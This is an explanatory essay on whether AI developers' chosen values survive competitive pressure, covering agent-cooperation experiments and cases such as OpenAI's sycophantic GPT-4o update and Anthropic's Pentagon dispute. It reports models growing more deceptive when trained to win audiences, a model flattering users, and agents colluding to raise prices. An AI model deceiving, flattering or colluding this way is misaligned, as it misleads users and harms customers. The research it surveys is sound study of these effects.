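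Llama's social media posts are an exception. They became both more popular and less deceptive, so winning an audience evidently does not always require more deception. The simulated audience also limits the study, though El and Zou did show Llama's sales pitches to people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons. They did not repeat this test for elections or social media, and no other team appears to have replicated the study.

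*Moloch's Bargain* shows training towards a goal, not selection among competing models. No model was eliminated and no company copied a rival. Han and colleagues suggest that researchers could analyse training on human feedback as cultural selection on AI, and audiences in El and Zou's study did select which messages a model learned from. But a developer controls that process and could refuse to train on winning messages that were false. El and Zou asked for truthfulness without rewarding it, so their result applies to developers who do the same.

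The audience's rewards also matter in contests between models. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), in which language models argued for a judge's approval, found that a judge biased towards one competitor made flattery much more common, while a fair judge reduced excessive competition. Pressure to survive does not always make agents behave worse. *The Energy Society* (2026) cites a simulated society in which scarce resources led agents to form more cooperative arrangements.

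### Whether cooperative agents outlast selfish ones

Other researchers have had language models play games like those used in laboratory experiments with people. An early example, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), describes a game in which 12 agents gave money to one another and each gift doubled in value. No two agents met twice, but givers could see how a recipient had treated others. After 12 rounds the richest half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

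In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over ten generations, while those running on GPT-4o became increasingly distrustful. Developers have since replaced both models. The experiment had no comparison without selection, so it is unclear whether selection caused these changes. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the strategies might have changed simply because of how each model rewrites what it reads.

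*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested four newer models with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate earn 3 points each, and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, which played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. More successful types then replaced less successful ones in a population of 12 until only one type remained.

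When the three types started in equal numbers, cooperative strategies won most often for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral ones narrowly led in the other two. A player who cheats in the first of 1,000 rounds faces 999 rounds of possible retaliation, so cooperating is in the player's own interest. The success of cooperation in such a game therefore does not show that a value can survive when it puts its holder at a disadvantage.

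Cooperation did worse when eight of the 12 players started out aggressive and each move had a 10 per cent chance of going wrong. Aggressive strategies took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs, depending on the model and prompt. Chance alone would have produced 67 per cent, so selection often had little effect either way.

Zúñiga Bolívar found that a model's developer predicted the outcome better than its generation did. *Not a Monolith* (2026) reports similar differences among the models of Chinese companies. Competition between companies can therefore select among models that differ somewhat in character. Training that improves reasoning may also change how models cooperate. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models become free riders in public goods games.

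Cooperation between AI agents can be bad for everyone else. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) studied a market in which rival firms decide how much to produce, and found that AI agents tended to cooperate when they played repeatedly. Firms that cooperate in such a market produce less and charge their customers more.

### Group competition among AI agents

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing group selection. It simulated 512 users, each of whom chose one of three AI models and told it to act either selfishly or for the collective good. The models had written strategies for each instruction in advance. Users met in random groups of 4 or 64 for 20 rounds, then each compared earnings with another user and sometimes copied that user's choice of model and instruction.

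The agents played a public goods game, a game in which half the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster, and a game about harvesting a shared resource. The table shows how many users had chosen the collective instruction after 2,000 generations, and how well the whole population did on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 100 (the best).

| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
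|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65 | 11% | 4 |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57 | 9% | 23 |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91 | 19% | 15 |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. Random groups of four sometimes consist entirely of cooperative agents, which then earn a lot and attract imitators. F, the share of variation that lies between groups, averages 0.25 in groups of four and about 0.016 in groups of 64. But a contribution in their public goods game costs 1 and returns 2 to the group, so a norm of always contributing would need an F above 0.5 to spread, which is higher than the average even in groups of four. Many of the collective strategies contributed only while others did, which probably helped them.

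Without selection, about half the users would have ended up with the collective instruction, so selection favoured it only in the resource game with small groups and worked against it in the other five cases. Even in that case, copying spread one company's model more than it spread concern for others. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had been adopted by 84 per cent of users, and nearly half of those were using its selfish strategies, which still left enough of the resource to regrow because the groups were small.

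The simulation applies selection to users' choices, while the models' values stay fixed. It also leaves out much that could protect a value. Willis and colleagues note that their users have no brand loyalty, can switch freely and care only about earnings. No user in this population would therefore accept lower earnings to have a considerate assistant. Groups also cannot keep norms of their own, because they dissolve after every game.

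Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested whether repeated interactions and group competition reinforce each other among AI agents, as Efferson and colleagues had found in simulations of people. They kept two teams of three agents together for a whole tournament. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma as individuals, against only the rival team, or against both teammates and rivals.

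| Model | Rate of cooperation as individuals | Against rivals only | Against teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the three models cooperated most in the combined version, mainly with teammates. However, each agent in that version was instructed to seek the highest score for its group as well as for itself. This gave agents a reason to cooperate with teammates, because a team earns 6 points when two teammates cooperate and only 5 when one cheats the other. Six of the 15 matches were between teammates, so cooperation within teams could raise the average even if agents cooperated no more with rivals.

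Qwen3 and Phi-4 also cooperated more in the first round against an unidentified opponent, but two of an agent's five possible opponents were teammates, so this too may have been a sensible choice. No team disappeared, grew or copied the other, and Tonini and Galke did not retrain the models. Their experiment shows that agents responded to a team goal, much as the players in Paris responded to a contest between pairs.

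A test of cultural group selection among AI agents would need lasting groups that develop different norms, and a way for successful groups to expand or attract imitators. Han and colleagues call for models of competition between organisations as well as between individual agents, since companies own many agents and can make them act together. The test would also have to let owners overrule the winning norm. Otherwise, researchers could not tell whether the owners had chosen a value or competition had selected it.

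## What deployed AI and its developers show so far

Outside simulations, owners can overrule what competition favours, and since 2025 AI companies have several times had to decide in public whether to do so. Like medical case reports, these events provide detail about individual cases but don't show how common such cases are. Most involve two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and they made the news because somebody complained, sued or published an essay. Even a perfect record would prove little in so small a sample. If values that competition disfavours survived only 55 per cent of the time, they would still survive in all of five independent cases about one time in 20. Several cases from the same company are even weaker evidence because they are not independent.

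### Users and a flattering model

OpenAI's Model Spec discourages flattery, but in April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then its main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. During training, a model writes answers, several signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

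A small change of this kind can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. Training favours the frank answer until users' ratings make up more than a third of the total score, after which it favours the flattering one.

Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' reaction. It completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday and began restoring the earlier version on the Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback.

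Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted a model that flatters users. As in El and Zou's experiment, training to please an audience changed the model in a way its developer had told it to avoid. But the withdrawal doesn't show that a written value outweighed market pressure, because users were also complaining loudly. OpenAI may have acted from principle, to protect its reputation, or both. It promised to let such problems block future launches even when user tests look good, which would test its commitment to the value more than a few embarrassing days did.

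Users pushed the other way that August, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitting that the company had "underestimated" how much users cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, links the reversal to lost subscriptions and reports that Altman also promised a warmer tone.

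OpenAI had already withdrawn the flattering April update and did not restore it, so the protest does not show that users wanted a flatterer back. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, emphasizes another grievance, a new component that decided which model would answer each question. Some users may have missed GPT-4o's warmth, and others its familiarity or the freedom to choose a model. The protest kept the model available for six more months and may have had a lasting effect on the tone of its successors. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

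### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute that followed, mostly from undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

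On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's leaders that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If they refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

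Competitors were ready to take Anthropic's place. xAI, the maker of Grok, had accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work earlier that week. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for the Defense Department, announced a deal for classified work reached on the day of the deadline. OpenAI said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, but its contract permitted all lawful purposes and tied the limit on weapons to existing law and Pentagon policy. That limit weakens if the government loosens the policy, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that did not depend on the government.

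Anthropic challenged the supply chain label in two courts because Hegseth had applied it under two different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from dealing with the company. But the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defence work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

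Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

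Anthropic has so far kept both limits at great expense. This is the clearest recent case of a company holding to a chosen value under pressure. But the Pentagon can buy from companies that accept its terms, so the limits no longer apply to its work, where they matter most.

The pressure also went beyond ordinary competition. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes. A buyer who goes elsewhere exerts selective pressure, but a government that forbids its contractors to deal with a company at all is punishing it. In the models, punishment can sustain almost any norm, and other AI companies will have noticed what happened to the one that refused.

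The two sides explain the punishment differently. Partly because the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a danger, Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The appeals judges in the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to block legitimate military work. *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (Bloomberg Government) reports that one of them called such technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing. Thayer (2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*) argues that an army cannot base its plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of something essential.

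Anthropic may have had reasons besides principle. Its stand pleased some customers, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. The company was still willing to do other military work. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the military and all four leading American developers, including Anthropic. The company's objection to autonomous weapons was partly about reliability, so it might drop that limit if the models became more reliable.

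The two limits were contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce technically, and it could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The dispute therefore did not test whether a disposition trained into Claude would survive. It did show that a government may act against a supplier merely because it suspects such a disposition, which is one way outside pressure could undo a developer's choices.

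### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that specify the protections a model needs once it has a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A company that holds back a model under these rules may only send its customers to a less careful developer, so several frameworks include a clause about competitors.

In April 2025, OpenAI adopted a provision that allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind has also said that its use of some protections may depend on whether others adopt them.

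Anthropic's clause has changed the most. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, allowed substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. A year later, Anthropic added that it might lower its safeguards if any leading developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026, in the week of the Pentagon's ultimatum, it dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever its own safeguards fell behind. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

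The effect of these clauses depends on which companies have them. Suppose three companies have safeguards rated 10, and each may lower them only after a competitor does, while staying above that competitor. None can go first, so all three stay at 10. If a fourth company with no such rule then releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 4, the other three may drop to 5, so the least careful company influences the standards of the rest.

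This is defensible, because one developer's restraint may reduce a risk very little when another is already exposing the world to it, and a company that states its conditions openly is more believable than one that promises to hold out whatever happens. But a value that a company drops when a competitor ignores it is not strictly a chosen value.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Nine months after dropping that promise, Anthropic nonetheless delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay runs from November to January and lasts at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained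 model. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision.

He called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic's lead over China is six months, the delay uses up nearly a quarter of it.

The delay seems to postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate of two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks, from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, as does everyone else's, so an AI model that starts training in January can use whatever the researchers have learned since November.

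| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These projections are also medians from the AI Futures Project's modelling, and they are very uncertain. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. The projections assume that developers keep waiting throughout the time AI is taking over AI research, when they would be most tempted to stop.

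The two judgements of the delay can both be right, because six weeks may be a real sacrifice for Anthropic and still protect the public very little. The sacrifice matters more to the question of whether a company can act on a value under competition, but nobody outside Anthropic can measure it.

Investors did not treat the announcement as bad news. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites Reuters in reporting that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day. The shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, less than two weeks after the company first sold shares to the public. One morning's trading is weak evidence, however. Better security also protects the company's most valuable property from theft, so caution and self-interest overlapped. But a reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post notes that Anthropic was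 also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work, which would be harder to explain as publicity.

Amodei thinks competition can reward restraint, and calls this a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. In cultural group selection terms, workers migrate towards a norm, and the companies they passed over imitate it. The norm could then outlast Anthropic's commitment to it. But the evidence is one executive's recollection, and the mechanism works only for practices that skilled people care about and can see.

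Amodei still rejects a full pause, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland disagrees and thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. If Lifland is right, even a company fully committed to caution could gain little time without an international agreement.

### Attempts to slow down together

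Amodei called for a general slowdown in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom". Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported the call, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it more cautiously, and the White House objected. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, analyses the appeal as a conflict between individual and group selection, the same conflict as in the models of costly norms.

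If the heads of competing companies all say they want to go slower, the present pace may well be one that the dominant actors did not choose. But saying so does not commit them to slowing down, and each could expect the others to keep racing. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares, and argues that nobody can rely on the industry to restrain itself.

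A slowdown agreed between competitors may also be illegal. The Associated Press reported that people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. They claimed that the companies' leaders had in effect formed an unlawful agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

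The suit may fail, but antitrust law does exist to stop companies from agreeing to offer customers less. If the shopkeepers who lost their free Sundays had all agreed to close again, their customers might have had a similar complaint. Firms may therefore need a government's permission to escape a result of competition that they all dislike.

In an open letter discussed in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 people at leading AI companies asked the United States to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, though they did not ask for a slower pace now.

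Governments have so far agreed on less. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and any of them could take advantage of the signatories' restraint. The Paris Call gives nobody a reason to join, whereas the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that did not.

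The governments of the United States and China, the world's two most powerful, have taken a small step with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline puts no limits on AI, but countries that later wanted limits would need a way to tell each other when something went wrong.

### Who can overrule a company's mission

OpenAI and Anthropic both began with a public mission and then needed far more money than donors would give. Each has tried to raise money from investors without giving them full control.

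Both are now public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. This lets a board give up profit but does little to force it to. Members of the public cannot sue directors for neglecting this duty, and shareholders can only if they own enough of the company. Unless the company's charter provides otherwise, holders of a majority of shares can vote to turn it into an ordinary corporation.

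OpenAI also has a non-profit foundation, which appoints and can remove the company's directors. In a reorganisation in October 2025, the foundation received about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft about 27 per cent. Investors gained too, because the new structure removed a cap on their profits. OpenAI had planned to end the non-profit's control, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Those officials, who had no shares to sell, defended this restriction on the company and also obtained an undertaking that directors would consider only the mission when deciding about safety and security.

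Formal control had proved weak once before, in November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman. The board had the legal power to do this, but the company's value lay largely in its staff, and nearly all of them threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many had shares they were about to sell. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone.

Anthropic relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under the arrangement it described in 2023, the trustees would eventually choose a majority of the board, but a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. People with money at stake can therefore remove the protection, just as members of British building societies could vote to cash in the societies' reserves. The required majority makes this difficult,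 and many shareholders may support the mission. Since November 2026, however, anyone has been able to buy Anthropic's shares, and new buyers may care less about the mission than early investors.

Under either structure, directors have yet to give up a large profit for the mission and prevail over investors who object, which would be the hardest test. Anthropic came close when it refused the Pentagon's terms, but its management wanted to refuse, so the trust did not have to overrule anybody.

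### What the companies wrote and what lasted

Published values are easy to compare from one version to the next, but an unchanged sentence does not guarantee unchanged behaviour.

| Written value | The text under pressure | Behaviour under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: models should not flatter | Stayed | An update broke it, and OpenAI withdrew the update |
| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Stayed, while most other military limits went | Anthropic held firm, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers |
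| Anthropic: stop training if safeguards fall behind | Anthropic dropped the promise | Anthropic later delayed a model voluntarily |

In the first row, the behaviour stopped matching the text for a few days, and in the last, it was more cautious than the text required. A researcher who read only the documents would have misjudged the behaviour in both cases. Comparing behaviour properly would mean asking every release the same questions, which is difficult because companies change their tests along with their models.

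Values may also weaken through exceptions. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution for its general-access models, while national security agencies have had separate models, called Claude Gov, since March 2025. The usage policy for the Pentagon allowed work that the commercial policy restricted, including offensive cyber operations. In 2025, the ordinary commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to remove the obstacle. That was sensible, since a public health agency has good reason to ask about dangerous germs. But if every important customer got an exception, the constitution could govern less and less of what Claude does even if its text stayed the same.

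Anthropic acknowledges in Claude's constitution that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure, and it doesn't present the document as what it would have written in a better world. If Anthropic is right, competition had already influenced Claude's values before they were written down, and a later release that kept all of them would also preserve that influence.
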